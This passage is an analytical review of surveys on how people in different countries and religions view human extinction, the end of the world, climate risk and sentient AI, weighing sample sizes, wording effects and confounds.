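Schubert and colleagues surveyed 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans using the question adapted from Parfit, which tests whether people find extinction *uniquely* bad or think mainly of the victims. Each respondent was randomly given one of five versions: one with no further information, one with sterility instead of death, one with a reminder of the long-term consequences, one in which humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived, and one about zebras. The researchers asked the main question only of people who had ranked the outcome with no catastrophe as best and extinction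 as worst.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad: UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| Sterility instead of death | 46.6% | 28.8% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50.3% | 39.5% |
| Wonderful future if humanity survives | 76.7% | 66.9% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44.3% | 34.6% |

The researchers ran the American study to see whether the British results would replicate, so they compared the versions within each country. Yet the British figure is higher in every row. In the plain version, the gap could easily be due to chance, with an interval from about −4 to +13 points. Pooling the four versions about humans gives 49% in Britain and 39% in the United States, a gap with an interval of about 5 to 16 points.

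This is better evidence of a national difference than anything in the US-China comparison, but it may have little to do with human extinction. Britons were also about 10 points more likely to find the extinction of zebras uniquely bad. They may weigh the end of any species more heavily, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. Only 35% of the British sample were women, against 49% of the American one. In both countries, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so a more reflective British sample could produce the same pattern. Careless answering is a less likely explanation, because random answers pull every figure toward 50%, and the British figures are higher than the American ones both below and above 50%.

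The gap is also small compared with the effect of wording. Describing a wonderful future raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 53 points in Britain and 48 in the United States. Even within Britain, 37% of a small sample of Oxford students found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, 13 points more than in the general British sample.

### How people respond to the threat

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in early 2013, with quotas for age, sex and region. Respondents were asked how likely humans were to be "wiped out" in the next 100 years and how people responded to the world's prospects, but not how bad extinction would be.

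They distinguished three responses: nihilism (a loss of belief in any social or moral order), fundamentalism (a retreat into certainty) and activism (a hopeful effort to change how people think and live). Respondents rated a strong and a weak statement of each, paraphrased in the table.

| Percentage who agree | Australia | Canada | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong activism: we must transform our worldview and way of life | 75 | 81 | 81 | 75 |
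| Weak activism: hope lies in a global movement for a fairer world | 66 | 75 | 66 | 65 |
| Strong nihilism: the future is grim, so we must look after our own | 44 | 46 | 51 | 49 |
| Weak nihilism: enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 32 | 35 | 35 | 32 |
| Strong fundamentalism: we face a final conflict between good and evil | 33 | 33 | 31 | 47 |
| Weak fundamentalism: we need to return to traditional religious teachings | 32 | 33 | 30 | 46 |
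| *At least a 50% chance that humans will be wiped out* | *24* | *23* | *19* | *30* |

Americans were much more likely than people in the other countries to agree with the two fundamentalist statements. They agreed no more than others with the remaining statements, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain this. The countries did not differ significantly on nihilism and differed modestly on activism.

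The label "nihilist" can mislead, because the strong nihilist statement combines a forecast with advice that a parent could accept without being a nihilist. The labels also don't divide people into separate types, since at least a quarter of all respondents agreed with both the strong nihilist and the strong activist statements. Randle and Eckersley say that the responses overlap and can coexist in one person.

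Americans were also the most likely to give humanity at least an even chance of being wiped out. The gap between them and Britons was 11 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 16. Belief in a final conflict may explain part of this gap. Across the four countries, about 39% of people who agreed with the statement about a final conflict thought the chance was at least even, compared with about 16% of everyone else. Agreement was 16 points higher among Americans than Britons, which would account for about 4 points of the gap if the link between the two beliefs is the same in both countries and nothing else explains it.

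People who saw at least an even chance of extinction were no more likely than others to support change. Strong activism was about equally common in both groups (77% against 78%), but strong nihilism was more common among those who saw at least an even chance (60% against 44%). A country where more people expect extinction might therefore not put more effort into preventing it.

### The end of the world in 21 countries

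Ipsos ran a much larger poll in March 2012, when there was much talk of a Mayan calendar that supposedly ended that year. *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012) reports that 14% of 16,262 adults in 21 countries agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Agreement was highest in Turkey and the United States (22% each) and South Africa (21%), and lowest in France (6%), Belgium (7%) and Great Britain (8%).

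The American and British samples had about 1,000 people each, so the 14-point gap between them is far larger than chance would explain. The 2013 survey found a gap in the same direction, using another company's panel and different wording. There is therefore fairly good evidence that, in those years, Americans were more likely than Britons to expect some kind of end. According to a 2026 account of end-times research by UBC, nearly a third of Americans expect the end in their lifetime. That is higher than the 22% found in 2012, but it doesn't establish a trend because the surveys were different.

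The poll in Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012) asked about how likely people thought "the end of the world" was, so someone who looks forward to it would have agreed as readily as someone who dreads it. The question was also only loosely about extinction, since some people expect to survive "the end of the world". The answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with no neutral option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. The poll also left out everyone over 64.

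The ranking of countries changed with the question, so the same poll could be used to name Turkey, China or Russia as the country most preoccupied with the end of the world. In Indonesia, 19% expected the world to end in their lifetime, but only 4% believed that the Mayan calendar marked the end. Belief in the Mayan prophecy was highest in China, at 20%, but China was not among the six countries that Ipsos lists as most likely to expect the end in their lifetime. Russians were the most likely to report anxiety or fear about 2012, at 14%.

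Newer polls tend to ask about particular dangers. *Existential threats*, published by The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, draws on an August 2024 survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The survey covers climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. People can worry about these threats because they fear a disaster far short of extinction.

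### Concern for future generations

Researchers have compared many more countries on concern for future generations. In *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) analysed survey data collected from 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011, who were asked whether society should reform for the benefit of future generations even if that meant some sacrifices now. A majority agreed in every country except Latvia, where 48% did. Agreement was above 70% in all the others except Lithuania, where it was below 60%.

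Latvia and Lithuania had just been through some of the deepest recessions in Europe, so people there may have objected to more sacrifices rather than to helping future generations. Answers also depend on how surveys ask the question. In European surveys from 1988 and 2008, the share expressing a similar concern ranged from 25% to 79%. In one survey, interviewers noted whether people brought up future generations themselves, while in the other, people chose from a list of reasons.

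People can care about future generations without minding extinction much. A question about future generations usually assumes that there will be future people and is about whether to make their lives better. Someone could believe that we owe clean air to whoever is born, but see no loss if nobody is. Ordinary people's survey answers also reflect this distinction. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, barely above the midpoint.

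In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019, asking separately about the quality and the number of future lives. Most said they cared about future generations, and many were willing to accept a somewhat lower standard of living for their sake. Comparing the national figures directly would require some care, because respondents were aged 16 to 65 in Sweden and Spain, but 18 to 54 in South Korea and 18 to 50 in China (Fairbrother, *How Much Do People Value Future Generations?*).

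In Fairbrother and colleagues' *Governing for Future Generations* (2021), many respondents were concerned about future generations but opposed policies to reduce global warming or the national debt. Trust in political institutions predicted support for such policies more strongly than this concern did. People who trusted these institutions were more confident that the policies would work and more willing to make sacrifices. So people in one country might give preventing extinction a lower priority than people in another because they expect their government to waste the money, even if they consider extinction just as bad.

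## Measuring end-times belief and its effect on responses to global risks

Religious belief could also affect what people want done about extinction. In an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2017) argues that Christian and Islamic teaching rules out human extinction, so believers will probably worry less about nuclear war, climate change and other possible causes. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument, and most measured how likely or severe people think a danger is, or what they would support doing about it. None directly asked people how bad human extinction would be or whether they would accept AI successors.

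### The doctrinal argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Christianity and Islam teach that every person has an immortal soul, that the dead will rise, and that they will then live for ever in heaven or hell.
2. If so, there will always be human beings, and humanity cannot go extinct.
3. Christians and Muslims accept this and conclude that extinction will not happen.
4. People who think extinction cannot happen worry less about its possible causes.

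Torres limits the first step to the most common interpretations of the two religions, and few believers would object to it. The second step is weaker. Torres compares extinction to that of the dodo, whose evolutionary line ended, but a Christian can consistently believe that a nuclear war might kill every living person and that God would then raise the dead. If "extinction" means that no human being will ever live again, the doctrine rules out extinction but not the war. To feel safe from the war, a believer also has to think that God decides when the world ends and won't let people end it first. Many Christians and Muslims do think this, but it doesn't follow from the immortality of the soul.

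For the third step, Torres cites a 2009 survey by Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee, which found that Christians overwhelmingly did not expect humans to go extinct. The survey didn't cover Muslims, so Torres infers their view from Islamic theology. This inference is risky because people often don't hold the beliefs their religion's teachings imply.

The fourth step leaves out most reasons for worrying about a catastrophe. Someone who is sure humanity will survive may still dread a war that kills billions. Torres cites a 2016 survey in which 11% of Americans said there was no need to worry about climate change because the apocalypse was near. Their reasoning is close to the argument's, but it relies on the end being near, not on extinction being impossible. They are a small minority in a country where far more people believe in the end times. Torres also cites a 2014 British study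 that gives the argument more support. Its Christian and Muslim participants saw little urgency in environmental problems, partly because they believed in an afterlife and in divine intervention.

Believing in an immortal soul might also make the end of the world less frightening. Levesque (2016), in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, describes five experiments by the psychologist Uri Lifshin and his colleagues. Participants who believed strongly in an immortal soul agreed more than others did with a scientific article predicting the end of the world, but not with an unrelated scientific article. In the last experiment, the researchers moved the disaster 50 to 200 years into the future, so that it would not kill the participants' friends or families, and found the same difference.

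"Accepting" here means believing the prediction, not being content with it. If soul believers thought their religion ruled out such an end, they should have been the ones to reject the article. The experiments therefore support the idea that belief in immortality reduces some of the fear of the end, but they count against the third step of the argument. Lifshin's samples were also small, with between 74 and 144 participants in four of the five experiments.

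### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan suspected that this question grouped together people with very different beliefs, so they developed a 25-item questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale. They refined it in six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in the United States and Canada. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports the main study, of 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction.

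After filling in the questionnaire, each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses*). The researchers asked participants how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three actions from the paper: spending 10% of American GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

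The table combines Petrova's account with those in StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*.

| Belief about the end | Differences between religious groups | People who held it more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| It is close | Muslims and evangelicals high, nonreligious people lowest | saw risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Smaller differences, with most people in every group agreeing that humans play a part | saw risks as more severe and supported extreme action more |
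| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Muslims and evangelicals high, nonreligious people lowest | supported extreme action less |
| I can influence it | Muslims highest | tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |
| It will be good in the end | Muslims and evangelicals high, nonreligious people low | tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |

The divine-causation result fits the revised doctrinal argument, in which God's control of the end matters more than immortality. But evangelicals and Muslims also tend to think the end is close, a belief associated with more support for action. Suppose support rises by 0.2 points for each step on the closeness scale and falls by 0.2 points for each step on the divine-cause scale. An evangelical who scores two steps above her secular neighbor on both scales would support action as much as the neighbor does. A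 researcher who compared evangelicals with secular people without measuring these beliefs would see no difference, and might wrongly conclude that beliefs about the end don't matter.

According to StudyFinds, end-times beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought global risks were, and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The 15% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between people's actual answers and the best prediction from their beliefs. That is substantial for a survey of attitudes, but knowing someone's beliefs would reduce the typical error in guessing their answer by only about 8%.

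StudyFinds misleadingly compares the 15% with the less than 6% explained by political conservatism. The second figure is the share of variation in *beliefs about the end* that conservatism explained, not the share of variation in responses to risk. The beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which is better evidence that politics isn't behind the results. But all the data come from a survey, so an unmeasured trait could explain both the beliefs and the responses.

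### Why would people who welcome the end try to stop it?

People who view the end positively supported extreme action more than others did, even after the researchers controlled for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. The researchers did not expect this result and call it puzzling.

One possible explanation is that people who look forward to a new world like the idea of overthrowing the government and social order, whether or not it reduces any risk. If so, the result should be strongest for that action and weakest for spending 10% of GDP. In an interview with DW, Billet also suggests that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that others find distressing. This might explain their tolerance of risk, and perhaps also their willingness to act, if they see fighting disaster as their part.

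Agreement bias is another possible explanation, since people who tend to agree with survey statements would appear both to welcome the end and to support martial law. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs, which could reflect either this tendency or sincere belief. Agreement bias can't be the full explanation, because people who agreed that God would cause the end supported extreme action less. Controlling for conspiratorial thinking probably removed some of the bias, if that questionnaire also asked people to agree with statements.

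Support for extreme actions is also an odd measure of priority. A person might want the government to put preventing pandemics first and still strongly oppose martial law. Billet's results may therefore reflect people's willingness to accept drastic measures as much as their desire to reduce global risks.

The results are even less informative about AI. The 1,409 participants were split among five kinds of risk, so only about 280 answered about technological risks, or fewer than 50 from each religious group if the groups were equal in size. The technological category also covered disinformation, so a strong response might have little to do with AI.

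### Short time horizons

The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce argued in 2013 that Americans who believe in the second coming of Jesus are less willing to support action on climate change because they have shorter time horizons and see less reason to make sacrifices for a future they don't expect to arrive. Billet disagrees with this kind of explanation. He told UC Irvine that people who thought the world would end soon were more supportive of extreme action, and that they care deeply about the future.

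The two findings can both be right, because believing in the second coming is different from thinking that it will happen soon. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022, using a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Its report, *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is ‘living in the end times’*, found that 55% believed Jesus would return to earth someday, but only 10% thought he would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Fewer than one in five believers therefore had a clearly shortened time horizon. Belief in divine control is a better candidate explanation, because everyone who expects the second coming expects God to bring it about. Researchers can't separate the two explanations by asking only about belief in the second coming.

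Pew also asked whether "we are living in the end times" and what would happen before Jesus returned. The figures in the last column of the table come from the same survey. Those for religious groups are taken from ChurchLeaders' *39% of Americans Believe the World Is Ending*, and the figure for all adults is from Pew Research Center (2022).

| | Living in the end times | Jesus will probably or definitely return in my lifetime | He will return after conditions worsen to a low point | Climate change is an extremely or very serious problem |
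|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 39% | 10% | 20% | 57% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% | 21% | 44% | 34% |
| Historically Black Protestants | 76% | 22% | 27% | 68% |
| Mainline Protestants | 31% | 6% | 18% | 55% |
| Catholics | 27% | 7% | 15% | 57% |

Members of historically Black churches are the most likely to think we are living in the end times and also the most likely of these groups to take climate change very seriously. They are about as likely as evangelicals to expect Jesus to return in their lifetime, so expecting the end soon can't explain the 34-point gap between the two groups on climate change.

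Premillennialism, the belief described in the third column, could explain part of the gap, since it is 17 points more common among evangelicals. But even if no one who held this belief took climate change seriously and everyone else did, that would account for only half of the gap. Politics is a more likely explanation. Most evangelicals are Republicans, and most Black Protestants are Democrats. Becka Alper, who wrote Pew's report, told Grist that within each religious group, Republicans were far less likely than Democrats to call climate change a serious problem.

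Christian teaching also gives believers a reason to act. Good Faith Media's *Political Affiliation More Influential Than Religion on Environmental Views* (2022) reports that 92% of highly religious Americans in the same survey completely or mostly agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the earth, but only 42% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem. Many seem to apply no doctrine to the climate, so predicting their views from doctrine would require knowing which one, if any, they apply.

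### Religion and climate risk in 28 countries

American results may not hold elsewhere. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026) analyzed answers that local teams collected from about 34,000 people in 28 countries between 2019 and 2023. Respondents rated on a scale from 0 to 10 how bad the effects of climate change would be for their own country and for the world.

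People who attended religious services more than once a month gave ratings 0.27 points lower for their country and 0.31 points lower for the world than people who never attended, after controlling for politics, age, sex, education, income and other factors. Individual ratings varied by about 2.2 points around the model's predictions, so the effect size is roughly 0.12 to 0.14, smaller than what researchers usually call a small effect. The gap between the political left and right was nearly three times as large. However, controlling for politics may hide part of religion's influence if attending services makes some people more conservative.

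On average, perceived risk did not clearly differ between religions. Religious people did seem to differ from nonreligious people, tending to see more risk in poorer countries, while most religious groups saw less in richer ones. For Orthodox Christians, the difference reversed at a GDP of about $16,300 per person. Most of the change between poor and rich countries was among nonreligious people, who saw much more risk in the rich ones.

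Religious attendance had some of its largest negative effects in the United States and Australia, and its weakest effects in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and China. Saunders (2025) compared Finland, Japan and the United States in his doctoral thesis, *The Ideological Contributors to Climate Change Risk Perception*, and found that the United States was an outlier in how much religious affiliation mattered. Someone who relied only on American surveys would therefore probably overestimate how strongly religion and views of risk are connected in other countries.

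The survey had no questions about the end times, so its results can't show whether churchgoers saw less risk because of their beliefs about the end. Lower trust in scientists, or opinions picked up from others in their congregation, could also explain the difference. Earlier studies that compared countries had conflicting results on whether religious people worry less. Several that Saunders and colleagues review found that more religious people were more concerned about the climate.

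People in countries with a Buddhist or Hindu majority rated the effects on their own country 0.55 points worse than people in mainly Christian countries. The gap in ratings of the effects on the world as a whole was smaller and could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence about religion, since it depends on a handful of Asian countries that differ from Europe and the Americas in many other ways. Because individual Buddhists and Hindus did not clearly differ from nonreligious people, we can infer little from the national gap about what individual believers think.

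### Beliefs that the scales miss

Billet and his colleagues tested their questionnaire only in North America, on nonreligious people and members of three religions that traditionally see history as linear, with an end. Petrova points out that the results might differ in societies that see time as cyclical or where belief in reincarnation is widespread.

In Hindu cosmology, for example, the world declines through four ages, dissolves and begins again. The present age, the Kali Yuga, is the last and worst, but by the traditional reckoning it has more than 400,000 years to run. A Hindu who believes this could agree that we are living in a final age but score very low on closeness. If asked whether the end would be good or bad, she might reasonably reply that the world has already ended many times. Some Buddhists expect the Buddha's teaching to fade from the world until a future Buddha, Maitreya,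 revives it. This need not involve the end of the world, and it is hard to say whether a "divine force" causes it.

Measures of religiosity have a similar problem. Saunders and colleagues note that attendance at religious services is high in Japan even though few people there say they personally believe in religion. A Japanese person who visits a shrine each month may therefore have very different beliefs from an American who goes to church each week, although both would give the same survey answer.

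The research has an even larger gap on Muslims outside the West, because end-times belief seems to be very common in some Muslim countries. Torres cites a 2012 poll in which 83% of Muslims in Afghanistan, 72% in Iraq and 68% in Turkey expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure who appears before the end, to come in their lifetime. Afghanistan and Iraq had been through years of war, which might encourage such hopes, but Turkey had not. None of the 28 countries in the climate study has a Muslim majority. American Muslims are a small minority in a mostly Christian country, so Billet's results for them may not apply to Muslims in Turkey or Iraq.

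### Why "the end of the world" is a poor substitute for extinction

In Billet's main study, 28.9% of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so this may not be a good estimate for the whole country. StudyFinds supports the figure by citing national polls in which 29% to 39% said they were living in the end times, but those polls asked a different question. In Pew's survey, at least three-quarters of the people who thought they were living in the end times did not say that Jesus would probably return in their lifetime. Many Christians believe that the end times began long ago or could last for centuries.

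Questions about extinction itself can give much lower figures. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected humans to go extinct within 100 years. Wording also matters, since 30% of Americans in the 2013 survey by Randle and Eckersley saw at least an even chance that humans would be "wiped out" within a century. The gap between 28.9% and 3.1% therefore does not measure how many people expect the end of the world but not extinction.

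Treating a question about how near "the end" is as a question about human extinction could even reverse a comparison between groups. Evangelicals in Billet's study thought the end was closer than nonreligious people did, but Tonn found that Christians overwhelmingly did not expect humanity to die out. A researcher who took "the end" to mean extinction would conclude from Billet's study that evangelicals are more likely than nonreligious people to expect it.

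Answers about how bad the end would be can be misread in the same way. Evangelicals and Muslims tended to say that the end would be good, but many of them, like Ruth, expect a better world with people in it and might be appalled by one without people. Their answers therefore don't show that they would welcome human extinction.

Only 22% of Turks in the 2012 Ipsos poll expected the world to end in their lifetime, while 68% of Turkish Muslims expected the Mahdi to come in theirs. The samples differed, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In Islamic tradition the Mahdi brings a period of justice before the last day, so someone can expect him soon without thinking that the world is about to end.

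A scale called "apocalyptic" may not measure belief about the end of the world. A researcher writing for the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan developed an "apocalyptic mindset" scale that includes questions about how bright or dark America's future will be and whether the country can overcome its problems. Someone who expects decades of bad government, but not the end of the world, could get the highest possible score. Billet and his colleagues found that the five beliefs their scale measures are distinct from general pessimism, so results from one scale may not apply to the other.

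Some people may not fully believe what they tell a pollster. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) argues that few of those who said in 2012 that the end was near can have meant it, because they didn't rush to visit their loved ones or take out large loans they never expected to repay. The argument relies on a general impression of how people behaved, not on a study of those respondents. It also assumes that a believer would stop leading an ordinary life, but Ruth, the premillennial Christian, might think she should go on working and paying her debts until Jesus returns. Still, some respondents probably were entertaining the idea without fully believing it, and one agree-or-disagree question isn't enough to identify them.

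Pollsters who ask whether the world will end could solve much of the problem by also asking whether any human beings will be alive afterward, on earth or anywhere else. That would distinguish Ruth, who would say yes, from Martin, who would say no.

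## Testing whether religious people reject artificial minds

Religious people may also differ from others in what they think a human being is. Jews and Christians read in Genesis that God made humans in his own image, and in the Quran God appoints humans as his deputies on earth. To someone who believes this, a thinking machine could seem like a fake person, and one that outlived humanity could seem to have wrongly taken the place God gave to humans. One hypothesis is therefore that believing God gave humans a special status makes religious people less accepting of artificial minds than other people are.

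"Less acceptable" could refer to at least four outcomes:

- Fear: does AI threaten people?
- Moral concern: is it wrong to mistreat an AI?
- Bans: should the law stop people from building artificial minds?
- Roles: would people accept an AI as their doctor, judge or preacher?

The same person can answer these questions very differently. Ruth, the premillennial Christian, might want to ban conscious machines because she thinks only God should create minds, yet not fear them because she trusts God to stay in charge. She might let an AI read her X-rays but walk out of church if one gave the sermon. If she thinks a machine can't have a soul, she may see no reason to protect it, or she may still object to cruelty toward it because she thinks cruelty corrupts the person who commits it. None of the four outcomes is the same as accepting or rejecting an AI successor.

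### The AIMS survey

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) covers the first three outcomes. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run it since 2021, and *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) presents its results as the first nationally representative data on the topic. The researchers recruit Americans through Ipsos and other panels and weight the answers to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They can't weight by religion in the same way because the census has no question about it.

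| Survey | Date | US adults | Support a ban on developing sentient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| Second wave | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| Supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 69% |
| Third wave | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Third wave, extra sample from Prolific | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | 57% |

The two 2023 surveys were only weeks apart, and the 7-point gap between their figures is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Questions in the regular waves are mostly about how people should treat sentient AIs, while the supplement focused on risk and safety, which may have made a ban seem more attractive. The rise from 58% to 62%, however, could easily be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports statistically significant changes in nine of 93 comparisons, and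 this rise is not one of them. People did see AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021, and attributed more of a mind to it.

The supplement is the most informative about religion. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) averaged related answers into eight scores. Three were about danger: existential risk, the threat to people now and in the future, and caution about new technologies. The other five were about trust in AIs, positive feelings toward them, the mental abilities of language models, the possible suffering of language models, and the treatment of AIs generally. They then tested which characteristics predicted each score, controlling for the other characteristics. Age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI each predicted at least five of the eight scores.

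Only three scores were about danger, so being religious must have predicted at least two of the others. Religious and nonreligious Americans therefore differ in more than how much they fear AI. But the number of significant results doesn't show how large the differences are. In a sample this large, a correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant, even though it would account for less than half a percent of the variation in people's answers. The differences also may not all point toward rejection, since believers could be both more cautious about AI and more trusting of it. The researchers hadn't preregistered these tests, so the results are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

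The caution score is a particularly poor test of the hypothesis because it averages support for three global bans, only one of which is on sentient AI. The others are on "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids". Someone who thinks God designed the human body might strongly support both of those bans and have no opinion about a conscious computer.

A better test would ask people whether humans rank above machines. The closest item in AIMS is the statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". If believing that humans rank higher led people to reject AI, those who agreed with the statement should also have feared AI more or cared less about how people treat AI. Pauketat and colleagues found no clear relationship between agreement and either attitude. But people can agree for secular reasons, and many may only have meant that machines should obey people.

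People who saw more danger in AI tended to trust it less, attribute less of a mind to it and care less about its treatment. So if religious and nonreligious people differ in how much they fear AI, they could also differ in moral concern for it, even if none of them had thought about souls. The correlation doesn't show which attitude comes first.

### A less religious sample

The extra Prolific sample from 2024 allows a rough check. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), 36% of the Prolific respondents reported no religion, agnosticism or atheism, compared with 22% of the main sample. The Prolific respondents saw less threat in AI and were less likely to support a ban, as the hypothesis predicts for a less religious group. But they also showed less moral concern for AIs, the opposite of what it predicts.

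Religion probably explains little of the 9-point gap between the samples in support for a ban. If religious people were 20 points more likely than nonreligious people to support a ban, a 14-point difference in the share of nonreligious people would change overall support by only 2.8 points. Religion would explain the full gap only if religious people were about 64 points more likely to support a ban.

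The samples differed in many other ways. Prolific respondents were more liberal and better educated, and 64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. The demographic differences that Pauketat and colleagues included in their model explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Whatever leads people to join Prolific and answer its surveys may matter more than any standard background characteristic.

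### Why would religious researchers favor development?

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers the same questions in May 2024. They used "subjective experience" to mean having a viewpoint of one's own, from which to see, hear or feel things such as pleasure and pain. More of the public (41%) than of the researchers (17%) agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience.

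More religious members of the public were more likely to support bans, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the researchers, however, those who were more religious were more likely to support development. The statistical models controlled for age, gender, political views and use of AI, so differences in those don't readily explain the results.

This result could well be due to chance. Each person rated a random seven of 14 statements about what developers and governments should do, so only about 250 researchers rated any one statement. If one in five were religious, that group would have about 50 people, and a few enthusiasts could noticeably change its average. The 95% interval for the difference between religious researchers and their colleagues would extend about 0.4 points either way on a scale from −2 to 2. Dreksler and colleagues treated these analyses as exploratory and did not decide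 in advance which variables to include. When researchers test several characteristics against several outcomes in two groups, some results will probably be statistically significant by chance.

Even opposite results in the two groups wouldn't be enough to show that religion works differently in them. Researchers would need to compare the two slopes directly:

*z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)*

Each *b* is the change in support per step up in religiosity, and each *SE* is its standard error. Suppose support for a ban rises by 0.10 points per step among the public (*SE* 0.04) and falls by 0.04 points per step among researchers (*SE* 0.07). The slopes have opposite signs, and the first is statistically significant. But *z* is 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain the difference between the slopes.

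Supporting development also differs from opposing a ban. Two-thirds of the researchers disagreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, but the average answer on whether developers should try to build it was almost exactly neutral. A religious researcher could therefore be unusually keen to build such systems without differing from colleagues on a ban.

If the reversal is real, nationality may explain it. The public sample was entirely American, while the researchers were authors at international conferences, and the team made special arrangements to pay those in China and Israel. Religious researchers may come more often from countries where both believers and nonbelievers are optimistic about AI. Comparing religious and nonreligious researchers from the same country would test this, but each group would be even smaller.

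Career choice is another possible explanation. Believers who think that building minds trespasses on God's work probably do not become AI researchers, so most believers in the profession never had that objection or have found an answer to it. This selection could remove the link between religion and support for bans, but it could reverse the link only if the remaining believers also had some reason to be keener than their colleagues on building artificial minds. Who replied could also have affected the result, because only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part.

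Religion could supply such a reason. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, considered the objection that only God can give a soul. He replied that God could give a machine a soul if he wished, and that people who built the machine would no more usurp his power than parents do when they have children. A researcher who agreed might see the work as taking part in creation.

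Support for bans also varies greatly between surveys. In this study, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Six months later, 57% of the AIMS respondents from Prolific supported a global ban on sentient AI. AIMS excludes people without an opinion from its percentages. Excluding neutral and undecided respondents here would raise the 31% to about 43%, which closes less than half of the gap between the surveys. That is still lower than any figure in the AIMS table, so comparing believers in one survey with nonbelievers in the other would be misleading.

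### Accepting AI in human roles

People who don't believe an AI can have feelings may still accept it in some jobs. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. The surveyed researchers had no majority holding this view for any task on the list. Someone who denies on religious grounds that machines can have experiences might therefore reject an AI therapist because they think it would be incompetent, rather than because they find it blasphemous. An atheist who thinks consciousness requires a living brain could reject it for the same reason.

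The psychologist Joshua Jackson and his colleagues tested how people respond to robot preachers in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). They compared visitors to a Buddhist temple who heard a robot preach with those who heard a human, then randomly assigned people at a Taoist temple to a robot or human preacher. In both places, people found the robot less credible and showed less religious commitment after hearing it. A third, online experiment suggested that listeners want a preacher to have a mind.

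These worshippers rejected an artificial mind in one role, preaching, but most of them can't have done so because they believed the biblical account of human status. They may have felt that a preacher should believe the sermon. Generalizing from this to machines that diagnose illnesses or drive buses would be risky, because sincerity matters less in those jobs.

### Does AI make people less religious?

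So far the assumption has been that religion shapes attitudes toward AI. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues propose an effect in the other direction. People have traditionally turned to gods and clergy for help with problems beyond human ability, they argue, and may do so less when machines can help. They used data on more than 3 million people and several designs:

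- Countries: they tested whether religion declined faster where there were more industrial robots.
- Metropolitan areas: they made a similar comparison within the United States, which removes differences between nations.
- Individuals: they followed New Zealanders over time and tested whether people in jobs more exposed to AI became less religious.
- An experiment: they had people read about advances in AI or in other fields, then measured their religious conviction.

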